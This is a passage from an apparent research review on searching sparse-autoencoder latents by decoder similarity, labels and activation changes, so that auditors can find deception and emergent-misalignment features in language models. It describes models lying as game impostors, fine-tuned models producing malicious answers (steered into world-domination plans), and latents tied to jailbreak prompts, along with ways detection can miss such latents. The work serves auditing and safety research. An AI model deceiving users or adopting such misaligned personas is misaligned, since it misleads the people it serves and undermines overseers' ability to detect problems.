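The last result shows the difference between talking about deception and deceiving. A score of 0.182 means that the latent was usually more active for the crewmates, who spend their meetings working out who is lying. An auditor who trusted its label would therefore have suspected the wrong players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the latent may track the analysis of deception. If lower activation were treated as the sign of deception, it would score 0.818, almost as high as the latent for acts of deception.

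A neighbour list could also mislead. Four of these latents have labels about deception or misleading people, but their scores range from 0.851 to 0.182. If their decoder vectors are close together, a search from the highest-scoring latent would return the inverted one, which scores 0.182, as a good match. The researchers don't report the cosine similarities between these vectors, which would show whether this happens.

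The two best latents may be detecting the role instead of the lies, since the test labels players only as impostors or crewmates. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, and their instructions differ from the crewmates'. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sorts statements from the game by both role and truth, which could help separate the two explanations. Crewmates rarely lie, so the same model produced all 1,616 crewmate lies in the collection by replaying situations with an added order to assert a particular falsehood. A latent for lying should fire on these lies but not on impostors' truthful statements.

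Neither latent helped with steering. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered Llama 3.3 70B with the best latents, weak steering didn't change how the impostors played, and strong steering made them incoherent. One impostor announced that "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY". A latent can be used to detect an impostor without causing the deception, so the failure of steering is compatible with successful detection.

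### Wrong labels, missing latents or many latents?

The silent latents in Gemma have at least three possible explanations, and each has different consequences for neighbour search.

Wrong labels account for some of the trouble. Besides latent 6442, the layer-16 dictionary has latent 8968, which Neuronpedia first labelled as being about political and media narratives. Two newer labels say it is about misrepresentation, so a keyword search of the first label alone would miss it. A fairer test of whether deception latents stay silent would use a latent whose labels agree. One example is latent 817 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which has three Neuronpedia labels about lying or false testimony. If it is active on the game's prompt but not on the model's lies, labelling errors can't explain the difference.

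If labels are the main problem, neighbour search could help, as long as the searcher first tests the seed latent on new text. The dictionaries in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) would be a better choice for repeating the game, because some of them are for chat versions of the newer Gemma 3 models.

It is also possible that the dictionaries have no latents for the act of lying, even though the models clearly carry information about it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, separated honest from deceptive responses in Llama 3.3 70B with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that probes on Gemma Scope latents worked about as well as probes on the full activations of Gemma 2 27B. So the latents, taken together, seem to keep most of the information a probe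 can use, which is possible even if no individual latent represents lying.

The idea that deception is spread over many latents fits more of the evidence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B played the impostors, and steering it with an honesty vector raised the crewmates' share of wins from about 49% to 80% or 95%, depending on the method. That vector wasn't limited to the direction of one latent. Steering with single latents had failed in the same game, though the steering methods also differed. In the Secret Agenda game, the only setting in which suppression sometimes stopped Llama's lies also involved three latents at once.

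Different kinds of lies may not share a common direction. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on others, using the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. At the deeper of two layers, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.84 when the model was told to convince the user of something false about itself, but 0.13, far worse than guessing, when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Probes trained separately for each kind of lie, on the model's activations after a follow-up question, scored at least 0.82. A search that starts from a latent for one kind of lie could likewise miss latents for another.

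The 43 concealment latents would make a good test of whether neighbour search can gather a scattered group, because an activation search found them without using their decoder vectors. One could compare the cosines of their 903 pairs with those of random vectors, which are typically about ±0.01 in Llama 3.3 70B's 8,192 dimensions. One could also list each latent's 20 nearest neighbours and count how many of the other 42 appear. If few do, an auditor who checks only the list for one concealment latent will miss most of the rest.

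## Starting from a change in the model: the search for misaligned-persona latents

The deception latents in the Secret Agenda study were doubtful seeds, because the researchers had chosen them by label and most stayed inactive during the lies. A neighbour search can avoid this problem by starting from a measured change in the model's activations. If extra training has made a model behave badly, a researcher can measure how the training changed the activations, then rank all the decoder vectors by their cosine similarity to that change. The change is the seed and, like the average of a group of latents, it doesn't have to match any single latent.

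Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, suggests that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious and sarcastic personas because such characters would give bad advice.

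### From 131,072 latents to ten

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, looked for these features in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, then gave both the original and fine-tuned versions the same medical questions. They recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, which they had found informative about the reply. They averaged the activations over the questions, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and ranked the 131,072 decoder vectors at the same layer by cosine similarity to the difference. They kept the top 200 latents.

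To choose a layer, they steered with each of these latents while the model answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet, and measured how much the probability of the bad option changed. The effects were strongest around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. They chose layer 11 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen, reviewed the 200 latents at each using labels and misalignment ratings from Claude, and picked ten per model. The table shows eight of the twenty.

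| Model | Latent | Cosine with the difference | Subject of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 127533 | 0.134 | offensive speech, often in an assumed identity |
| Llama | 33274 | 0.119 | opposites, including prompts for an "AntiGPT" |
| Llama | 16205 | 0.090 | abusive relationships and manipulation |
| Llama | 130649 | 0.088 | grandiose and supremacist language |
| Llama | 87027 | 0.081 | prompts to ignore safety rules and act evil |
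| Qwen | 94077 | 0.141 | sarcasm |
| Qwen | 89766 | 0.083 | fictional villains |
| Qwen | 85078 | 0.077 | code-injection attacks |

Several of the twenty latents fit the idea of a persona, such as those for villains, sarcasm and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Others are about topics such as scams and climate-change denial.

When Arditi and Chen steered Llama with latent 87027, its answer to a prompt offering one wish was a nuclear meltdown. With latent 16205, it produced a plan to rule the world by controlling what people watched and read. With another of the ten latents, one for nonsense, it produced advice to earn money by folding a paper clip 17 times. Switching off all ten latents at once significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers in each fine-tuned model without making the answers less coherent, though some misalignment remained.

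The cosines are low. By the rule for random vectors, the highest cosine among 131,072 random vectors would be about 0.08 in either model, and the lowest cosines among the chosen latents are no higher than that. One reason the cosines are low is that the difference mixes many changes. If it were the sum of 56 equally long, perpendicular parts, each part would have a cosine of only 0.134 with the whole. The squares of the ten Llama cosines add up to 0.11, so if those decoder vectors were perpendicular, they would together account for about 11% of the difference's squared length.

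A latent can rank first in a similarity search even when its cosine with the seed is low. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice and a dictionary built to compare two versions of a model. When the researchers ranked the dictionary's latents by similarity to persona vectors, the main misalignment latent came first, with a cosine of about 0.17. They had already found this latent by other means, but the ranking shows that a search from a behavioural seed would have found it immediately.

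The Llama and Qwen results also held up when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. The three top-200 lists had 145 latents in common for Llama and 158 for Qwen. All ten chosen Llama latents and five of the ten chosen Qwen latents appeared on all three of their model's lists.

The chosen latents' activations also rose in models trained on good medical advice, though less than in models trained on bad advice. Part of the measured change must therefore come from fine-tuning in general or from the medical subject matter.

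### What the score measures

The score looks as if it measures how much more active each latent became, but it also depends on the latent's neighbours. Let Δfⱼ be the change in latent j's average activation, and Δε the change in the average of whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Both versions of the model use the same dictionary, so the bias cancels, and the difference between the average activations is

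δ = Δf₁ d₁ + Δf₂ d₂ + … + Δf_F d_F + Δε

If every decoder vector has length one, the dot product with latent i's decoder vector is

δ · dᵢ = Δfᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Δfⱼ cos(dⱼ, dᵢ) + Δε · dᵢ

Dividing by the length of δ turns this into the cosine similarity without changing the ranking, since that length is the same for every latent. The first term is the change in the latent's own activation. The second is the sum of the other latents' changes, each multiplied by that latent's cosine with latent i. The third is the component of the reconstruction error along dᵢ.

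A latent can therefore rank high without having changed. In an invented example, an evil-persona latent has a cosine of 0.2 with a sarcasm latent, 0.6 with a villain latent and −0.5 with a nonsense latent. The sarcasm and villain latents have a cosine of 0.5, the other pairs are perpendicular, and there is no reconstruction error.

| Latent | Own change | Contribution from the others | Total | Cosine with the difference |
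|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Fictional villains | 0 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| Nonsense | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The villain latent gets 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 from the evil persona and 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 from sarcasm, so it ranks second although it never became more active. The nonsense latent became more active but ranks last because it points partly away from the evil persona.

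Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. They took the model's average activation on answers that showed more willingness to accept correction and subtracted its average on answers that showed less. The resulting vector pointed strongly along latent 3517, although that latent was rarely active on either set. The cause was latent 14004, which was active mainly on the less willing answers. Its cosine with 3517 is −0.82, so a drop of 10 in its activation adds 8.2 to the score of 3517.

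Running the difference vector through the encoder doesn't solve this. The encoder's offsets are set for whole activations, and subtraction removes the large part that all activations share. When Mayne and colleagues tried it, the most active latents were almost the same as for a vector of zeros. The top latent's activation was 95 for the real difference and 89 for the zeros. They propose encoding each activation first and then subtracting, which gives Δfᵢ directly.

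Steering would not expose the mistake in the invented example either, because adding the villain latent's decoder vector also moves the activation towards the evil persona. Switching the villain latent off would expose it, since nothing would change. Arditi and Chen switched off ten latents together, so their test doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Ranking by the change in activation

Wang and colleagues encoded each model's activations before comparing the models, using a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents. They ran 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour through the original model and nine versions fine-tuned on insecure code or obviously bad advice. They then averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except those in the system message, and ranked the latents by how much this average increased after fine-tuning.

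The researchers steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with any of these ten could reduce their misalignment.

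The strongest latent, a "toxic persona" latent, ranked 10th by increase in activation. It is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play one. Three latents for sarcasm ranked 31st, 55th and 89th, and the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. If the researchers had stopped after 200 latents, as Arditi and Chen did, they would have missed those six.

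Some of the six latents have harmless labels, such as "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration". A label search for misalignment would have missed them, and a researcher reading a ranked list might have missed them too. Only steering showed that they were relevant. Arditi and Chen used labels and ratings as well as steering to pick their ten, so their method was more likely to miss latents like these.

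Wang and colleagues also compared the decoder vectors of their ten latents. These vectors are more similar to one another than those of random latents, and the four most similar belong to the three sarcasm latents and one for sarcastic advice on what not to do. A neighbour search from one of these four might therefore have found the other three, but that depends on how many of the remaining 2.1 million latents are even closer to the starting latent. Wang and colleagues don't report that number. The toxic persona latent isn't in this group of four, so a search from a sarcasm latent could have missed the most important latent.

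Both this study and the one on Llama and Qwen found latents for sarcasm and for jailbreak personas, but the latents can't be matched one to one because the models are different. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, because it uses Arditi and Chen's dictionaries but ranks latents by the change in each latent's activation. It also compares models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field alone would cancel out.

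They selected candidates mainly by label from the top 200 latents in each field, 33 for Llama and 25 for Qwen. Four of the Llama latents and five of the Qwen latents made an aligned model misbehave when used for steering. Three of the four Llama latents and one of the five Qwen latents were already in Arditi and Chen's results. These latents had become more active themselves, so their neighbours can't be the only reason for their high cosines.

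The order of the ranking was less informative. In Llama, latent 130649 had the strongest effect but ranked only seventh by cosine among Arditi and Chen's ten. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 24.6% of the time, slightly more than fine-tuning had. Across the four models in the study, Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a latent's rank by activation change and its effect in steering.

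Selecting latents by their labels did help within the top 200. When the researchers steered Llama with 50 random latents from that list, each latent's highest rate of coherent misalignment averaged 0.06%, compared with 2.22% for the selected latents. In Qwen, the averages were 0.20% and 3.28%. The researchers did not test latents with equally alarming labels from outside the top 200, so it is unclear how much the ranking adds to a good label search.

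In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) offer stronger evidence that latents found this way contribute to the behaviour. They shortlisted latents in Llama 3.1 8B by change in activation, and kept those that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the model again with a penalty for pushing these latents in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while the model still learned most of its narrow task. The penalty depends on the latents' activations, so a latent that always stayed inactive could not have contributed to this reduction. After much longer training, misalignment returned, possibly through other latents or layers.

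A search for increases also misses latents that fine-tuning weakens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the other end of the GPT-4o ranking. The latent whose activation fell most is active on explanatory writing and at the start of the assistant's replies. Raising it again brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, while incoherence stayed below 1%. In a ranking by cosine, such latents would tend to be at the bottom, with the most negative values, but Arditi and Chen looked only at the top.

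### Attribution on the bad answers

The latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore tried an attribution search, which requires only the misbehaving model. They took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each pair containing a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt.

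They used a variant of the usual attribution estimate. For each latent and each token of the prompt, they multiplied the estimated effect on the answer by how much further the activation lies along the latent's decoder vector than it does on average text. They averaged this product over the prompt, then subtracted the result for the aligned answer from the result for the misaligned one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so only the estimated effect differs between them. Because the average covers only prompt tokens, a latent that is active only while the model writes its answer receives no attribution.

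The researchers then steered with the top 100 latents from this attribution ranking and the top 100 by change in activation. The attribution list contained more latents that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

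One latent ranked first by attribution in both experiments. Steering with it had the largest effect of any latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It activates most strongly on political argument, often emotionally charged, and the researchers named it the "provocative" latent after seeing how it changed the model's answers. A search of latent labels for flattery would probably miss it, and its decoder vector might not be close to those of latents for praise.

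Attribution gave Dupre la Tour and Mossing more latents that work in steering, but they don't report how many latents the two lists share or which useful ones appear only on the attribution list. It isn't clear, for example, whether the provocative latent was also in the top 100 by change in activation.

Attribution can also give high scores to inactive neighbours. To simplify the calculation, the researchers ignored the encoder and used the dot product of the whole activation with each decoder vector. The villain latent in the invented example could therefore score well even when inactive, because it points partly in the direction of the evil persona. An auditor should still check that a high-scoring latent is active on the prompts.

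### When to trust a behavioural seed

A seed based on behaviour is safer than one chosen for its label when the behaviour is known and the auditor can compare the model with and without it. A wrong label can't misdirect the search, because the seed has no label. The initial choice of layer also matters less, because the auditor can measure the change at every layer that has a dictionary and see where steering works best.

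But the seed can mostly reflect a change other than the one we are looking for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared the activations of narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web text. Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write about the subject of its fine-tuning. For example, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave stock tips when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. A neighbour search seeded with that difference might rank latents for investment above any for malice.

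The remedy is to fine-tune a second model on good advice about the same subject. If B, G and O are the average activations of the bad-advice, good-advice and original models, then the seed B − O reflects both the subject and the badness of the advice, while B − G should reflect much less of the subject. Vetter and colleagues had such controls for every field. Arditi and Chen trained a good-advice model but still computed their seed relative to the original model.

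The ranking also depends on the prompts, though they need not provoke the bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced their 44 test prompts with examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and the three sarcasm latents still ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the other six latents dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor with only the training data could therefore find the most important candidates, but would need to test for bad behaviour to tell which of them affect it.

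The dictionary also has to contain the relevant latents. In Arditi and Chen's tentative comparison, a dictionary trained only on general text yielded fewer misalignment latents than dictionaries trained partly or wholly on conversations. OpenAI's dictionary was also trained only on general text and still yielded misalignment latents, but it was 16 times as large and was trained on about 200 times as many tokens.

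These methods are harder to apply to a deployed model. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively simple, because the misbehaviour was already known, was easy to reproduce and appeared after brief fine-tuning. A company's normal training changes much more at once, so the difference between a model's first and last versions would contain thousands of changes unrelated to safety. If the bad behaviour appears only in some answers, the auditor can use attribution, or subtract average activations on good answers from those on bad answers to the same prompts. The derivation, including its caveat about neighbours, applies to any such difference.

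An auditor can use the cosine ranking as a shortlist and then measure how much each latent's activation has changed. If a high-ranking latent's activation hasn't changed, the next step is to check the latents whose decoder vectors have large positive or negative cosines with its decoder vector, since the change may well have happened in one of those.

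## Measured comparisons of decoder neighbours and similar labels

The searches described so far started from a few deliberately chosen seeds. Several studies have compared decoder vectors with labels, activations or effects across many latents. The researchers weren't trying to test neighbour search, and most of the latents concern ordinary words and topics. But compared with single examples, the results give a better idea of how often close latents are related and how often related latents lie far apart.

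### Two lists for the same seed

In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) took six latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They listed the nearest latents to each, ranked first by decoder cosine similarity and then separately by the similarity of their automated labels. This amounts to running a neighbour search and a label search from the same seed latent.

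The researchers wanted to know how much context each latent uses, which they call its nonlocality. When a latent is active on a token, they calculate how strongly a small change to that token, or to each earlier one, would change the latent's activation. Dividing by the total turns these influences into shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to one. The nonlocality is the entropy of the shares:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

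H is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 5 bits if 32 tokens share it equally. Lin and colleagues average H over a latent's 32 strongest activations. They allow 128 tokens of context, so the highest possible value is 7 bits.

The table gives paraphrased labels for the three nearest latents on each list, for two of the six seeds. The number after each label is its latent's nonlocality in bits.

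| Seed | Nearest by decoder vector | Nearest by label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, reliability or suitability: 1.50 | Approval: 1.55 | Quality control and standards: 3.93 |
| | Improvement: 1.40 | Suitability: 4.07 |
| | "Best" or "optimal": 1.53 | Choosing suitable products: 4.52 |
| People named Robert: 0.98 | Smoking and health: 1.81 | The name "Robert": 1.00 |
| | The name "Robert": 1.00 | Particular people or names: 4.76 |
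| | The word "once": 1.50 | Particular people or names: 3.62 |

For the first seed, all three label neighbours are about quality or suitability. None of the three decoder neighbours is strictly about either, but one is about being the best and all three involve a favourable judgement. Precision at 3 for the decoder neighbour search is therefore 0%, 33% or 100%, depending on how broadly the topic is defined.

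One of the Robert seed's three decoder neighbours fits, and it also comes first on the label list. The other two label neighbours are about names in general. Nothing in the labels connects Robert with smoking or the word "once".

Of the six seeds, latent 13603 (conditional language and uncertainty) is probably the most interesting to someone auditing a model's honesty. Its three nearest latents by label all concern conditions, possibility or uncertainty. The labels of its three nearest by decoder vector concern medical procedures, invitations to take part, and disappointment. If the labels are right, an auditor searching by decoder vector for expressions of doubt would have found none in the top three.

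Decoder neighbours use about as much context as their seeds. In the table, their context use differs from the seed's by about 0.3 bits on average, compared with 2.4 bits for the label neighbours. Lin and colleagues explain this with two hypothetical latents that both have labels about beauty. One is active on the word itself, while the other is active when a passage describes something beautiful, which depends on the whole passage.

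The same could be true of deception. One latent might be active on the word "lied", and another on a story in which somebody misleads a friend without the word appearing. If decoder neighbours usually have similar nonlocality, a search from the first latent would tend to return other latents for single words. An auditor who wants latents that track what is happening in a conversation would do better to start from a seed that depends on a lot of context. But the evidence for this similarity comes from six seeds with ten neighbours each, and the lists don't give the cosines, so some of the nearest latents may not be very near.

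### A safety latent that marks the start of a text

Lin and colleagues also used nonlocality to check latents that other researchers had selected as useful for stopping jailbreaks. The selection method, an activation search, compares a plain harmful request with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak prompt and keeps the latents whose activity on the request differs most. Lin and colleagues repeated this search on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and got 25 latents.

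Of these, 21 had a nonlocality of zero. They were active almost only on the first token of the plain request, and a wrapped request doesn't come at the start of the text. They therefore seem to mark where a text starts rather than whether it is harmful.

Steering with the 21 latents still worked, although they don't respond to content. The researchers tested 404 harmful requests inside a kind of wrapper they had not used in the selection. The model resisted 51.1% of the requests without steering and 91.1% with the 21 latents. Steering with the other four latents, which do respond to content, gave 50.4%. A random direction of the same size as the 21-latent direction gave 63.0%.

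These 21 latents are safety-relevant only in the steering sense and are otherwise superficial. An auditor who used one as a seed would probably get a list of latents about the beginnings of texts. The auditor could detect this risk before the search with a rough check of nonlocality, which needs only the seed's strongest examples and a copy of the model.

### Labels follow decoder vectors loosely

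Zhang and Wang compared decoder similarity with label similarity on a much larger scale, using 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 dictionaries for small models such as GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors and between two vectors representing the meanings of the labels.

The rank correlation between the two was 0.42, where 1 means the pairs are in the same order in both and 0 means the orders are unrelated. It was positive in 130 of the 136 dictionaries, with a median of about 0.43, so a few unusual dictionaries can't explain it. The trend also held when the researchers based the labels on different amounts of text around each activation, from 8 to 64 tokens.

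A rank correlation of 0.42 means that when two pairs of latents are chosen at random, the pair with the closer decoder vectors also has the more similar labels about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 64% figure assumes that the two kinds of similarity jointly follow a normal distribution.

Zhang and Wang take the result as support for using decoder cosine to measure whether two latents are redundant, and labels were much more alike for pairs with a cosine above 0.7 than for pairs below 0.3. The result is weaker support for a neighbour search, which has to choose between latents that are all fairly close to the seed. The correlation is also compatible with the lists of Lin and colleagues, because a trend across the whole range of cosines can hold even when a latent about smoking comes first on the list for Robert.

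Wrong or vague labels must lower the correlation somewhat, because they add noise to the comparison even when the two latents are closely related. With perfect labels the correlation would presumably be higher, though by an unknown amount.

### Similar labels on distant latents

A neighbour search also fails when related latents lie far apart, because the searcher never sees them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, measured something close to this while testing a new way to write labels. (They are a different team from the one behind Llama Scope, whose dictionary they used.)

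The researchers sampled 2,000 latents from the 32,768-latent dictionary for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which gives just under two million pairs. They took the 10% of pairs with the lowest decoder cosines, about 200,000, and counted how many were also among the 10% with the most similar labels. If labels were unrelated to decoder vectors, the expected overlap would be 10% of the selected pairs.

| Source of the labels | Distant pairs with very similar labels | Average label similarity of distant pairs |
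|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Claude's labels on Neuronpedia | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

He et al. treat every such pair as a sign of bad labelling, because they hold that latents with very different decoder vectors shouldn't have nearly the same description. In one of their examples, Neuronpedia labels one latent as technical terms for web development and another as technical terms for databases and software. SAEExplainer more specifically describes the first as the parts of a web page that control its layout, and the second as code that fills a database or changes its structure. On this view, the two latents looked similar only because Neuronpedia's labels were vague.

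The same pair can also be seen as a miss for neighbour search. Both latents are about code for websites, so an auditor looking for all such latents would want both, but a neighbour search from one would be unlikely to return the other. More specific labels wouldn't change that, and they make it harder to notice that the two latents have something in common.

The percentages also apply in the other direction, because both groups contain a tenth of all pairs and the overlap is therefore the same share of each. With the default labels, 15.92% of the pairs with the most similar labels are also in the most distant tenth. If those labels are accurate, a neighbour search would miss at least this share of the closest matches in meaning, because someone who reads only the top 20 neighbours would also miss pairs in the middle of the cosine ranking.

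How many of these are real misses depends on which labels you trust. The rate is 15.92% with the default labels, which come from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and 6.66% with labels from a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so vague labels must account for at least part of the 15.92%. SAEExplainer's labels give the lowest rate, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate. SAEExplainer writes its labels from the decoder vector itself, which the researchers add to the activations of a language model trained to describe it. A method that uses only the vector will tend to give different descriptions to different vectors. Claude's labels don't have this advantage, so 6.66% is probably the fairest of the three figures.

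Among random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest tenth of cosines would be those below about −0.02. If the real decoder vectors are even roughly similar, most of the "distant" pairs are nearly perpendicular, just like most other pairs. The few with strongly negative cosines might well be related, since a latent for agreeing and one for refusing could point in opposite directions. Reading the bottom of the ranking as well as the top takes an auditor little extra work.

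The same experiments suggest how much a label search can miss. The researchers had a language model write ten sentences from each label, then checked whether each sentence activated the latent to more than half of its recorded maximum. At the same layer, 34% of sentences written from the default labels passed this test, compared with 56% for Claude's labels and 58% for SAEExplainer's.

For example, GPT-5 labelled one latent as being for present-tense verbs that end in "-s", but a sentence written from that label didn't activate it. SAEExplainer labelled the same latent as being for film titles that contain the word "Hates", and a sentence full of such titles activated it strongly. A search for hatred in GPT-5's labels would have missed this latent. Its decoder neighbours might include other latents for hatred or film titles, but nobody has reported what they are.

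### Neighbours as hard test cases

The research group EleutherAI found a different use for decoder neighbours in July 2024. To test a latent's label, it gave Llama 3 70B the label and a few passages, and asked which passages activated the latent. The model was right more than 80% of the time when the non-activating passages came from random text. This figure averages its accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on non-activating ones, so guessing would give 50%.

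The test is easy when the wrong answers are random text. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label mentions only "stop". Very few random passages contain "stop", so the label will seem nearly perfect even though it is too broad. EleutherAI therefore took the wrong answers from the ten latents with the closest decoder vectors, using the ten passages that most strongly activated each one. Accuracy fell to about chance, then rose again when the passages came from more distant neighbours.

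This is some of the best evidence that close neighbours are related to the seed. If the ten neighbours had been as unrelated to the seed as Robert is to smoking, the model would have rejected their passages easily, but it mostly couldn't tell them from the seed's own. Several of EleutherAI's experiments used a GPT-2 dictionary with about 132,000 latents. If this one did too, feature splitting might explain why its result favours neighbour search so much more than the Gemma lists do. EleutherAI reports no results for individual latents, so the average could include seeds whose neighbours were easy to reject.

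EleutherAI points out that similar latents are often active on the same passages. It didn't remove passages that activated both, so some answers counted as wrong were correct.

Suppose the model judges every passage correctly 80% of the time, and a share s of the neighbours' passages also activate the seed. The model will accept 80% of those, and the test will count each acceptance as a mistake. Accuracy on the neighbours' passages is then 0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s, or 0.8 − 0.6s. Overall accuracy is the average of this and 0.8, or 0.8 − 0.3s. It falls to 50% only if s is 1, meaning that every passage from every neighbour also activates the seed. That seems unlikely, so the labels must be too broad to separate close latents.

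Labels therefore don't help an auditor much in telling neighbouring latents apart. If ten neighbours of a deception latent all have labels about deception, the labels probably won't show which of them is active on white lies and which on fraud, so the auditor has to read the text that activates each one.

The later paper *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) again recommends decoder neighbours as a source of harder test cases, but gives no new scores for them. It also describes a kind of latent for which a neighbour search might have an advantage. Latent 157, in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, makes the model write words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and a model given a label based on that text picked out activating passages only about 60%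 of the time.

Paulo and colleagues suspected that such latents are easier to describe by their effects. They steered Gemma with a set of latents from the same layer, had a language model describe what changed in the output, and scored how well each description fitted. Latents whose ordinary labels scored worst tended to do slightly better on this test.

A label search is unlikely to find a latent like this, because the latent's label describes the wrong thing. But if another latent with a good label also promotes words about reputation, the two decoder vectors may well be close, especially in a layer as late as 32 of 42. This is a good reason to expect that neighbour search sometimes finds latents that label search misses. The paper doesn't list the neighbours of latent 157, so this hasn't been confirmed here. The safety equivalent might be a latent that makes a model write denials, whatever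 the conversation is about.

### Latents that are active together

A searcher can also find related latents without using decoder vectors or labels, by checking which ones are active on the same text. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li et al., 2024) grouped latents by how often they were active together and found that, on a coarse enough scale, latents in the same group also clustered in decoder space far more than chance would predict. Latents for mathematics and code formed one such cluster.

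That result is about large regions, but a neighbour search looks at single latents, and Zhang and Wang give figures at that scale. They took pairs of latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 and sorted them by how much the tokens on which each latent was active overlapped. For comparison, they did the same with pairs whose cosine was below 0.3 but whose latents were active about as often.

| How the two latents' activity overlaps | Cosine at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
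|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same tokens | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One mostly contained in the other | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Partly the same tokens | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Largely separate tokens | 21.5% | 80.0% |

The first row is mostly useless to a searcher. If two latents are each active on at least 80% of the other's tokens and point in nearly the same direction, the second adds little to the first. The next two rows include narrower or broader versions of the seed. These can be useful, but an activation search would also have a good chance of finding them, because text that activates the seed often activates them.

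A neighbour search is most useful for finding pairs like those in the last row, but these pairs also seem the most likely to match only superficially. To find out what they have in common, the researchers collected new examples for each latent and showed them to GPT-5.6 Sol without saying which pairs had similar decoder vectors. The model judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

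In both rounds, it described 15.8% of the close pairs as two distinct types of the same thing. For 51.4%, it didn't have enough evidence to judge both latents in at least one of the rounds. Among the pairs it could assess, about a third were distinct types of the same thing, compared with about 8% for pairs with dissimilar decoder vectors. In one close pair from a Pythia dictionary, with a cosine of 0.76, one latent was active on "they" and the other on "he" and "she", and the two were never active on the same token.

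Zhang and Wang think this happens because a dictionary can divide one idea among several latents by context, which they call sharding. For example, it might have one latent for colour in descriptions of women and another for colour at the start of a sentence. Each would add nearly the same direction when active. If a dictionary divided deception in this way, a neighbour search would work very well for finding the pieces. But their examples are pronouns, determiners and forms of "to be", and it's hard to know whether more abstract ideas behave the same way.

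The number of close neighbours also depends on the seed latent. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. In the median dictionary, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many partners with a cosine of at least 0.7 as the average active latent. A latent for something as rare as planned sabotage is unlikely to be in that quarter, so auditors may find fewer close neighbours for it than for a common latent.

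### Following latents from layer to layer

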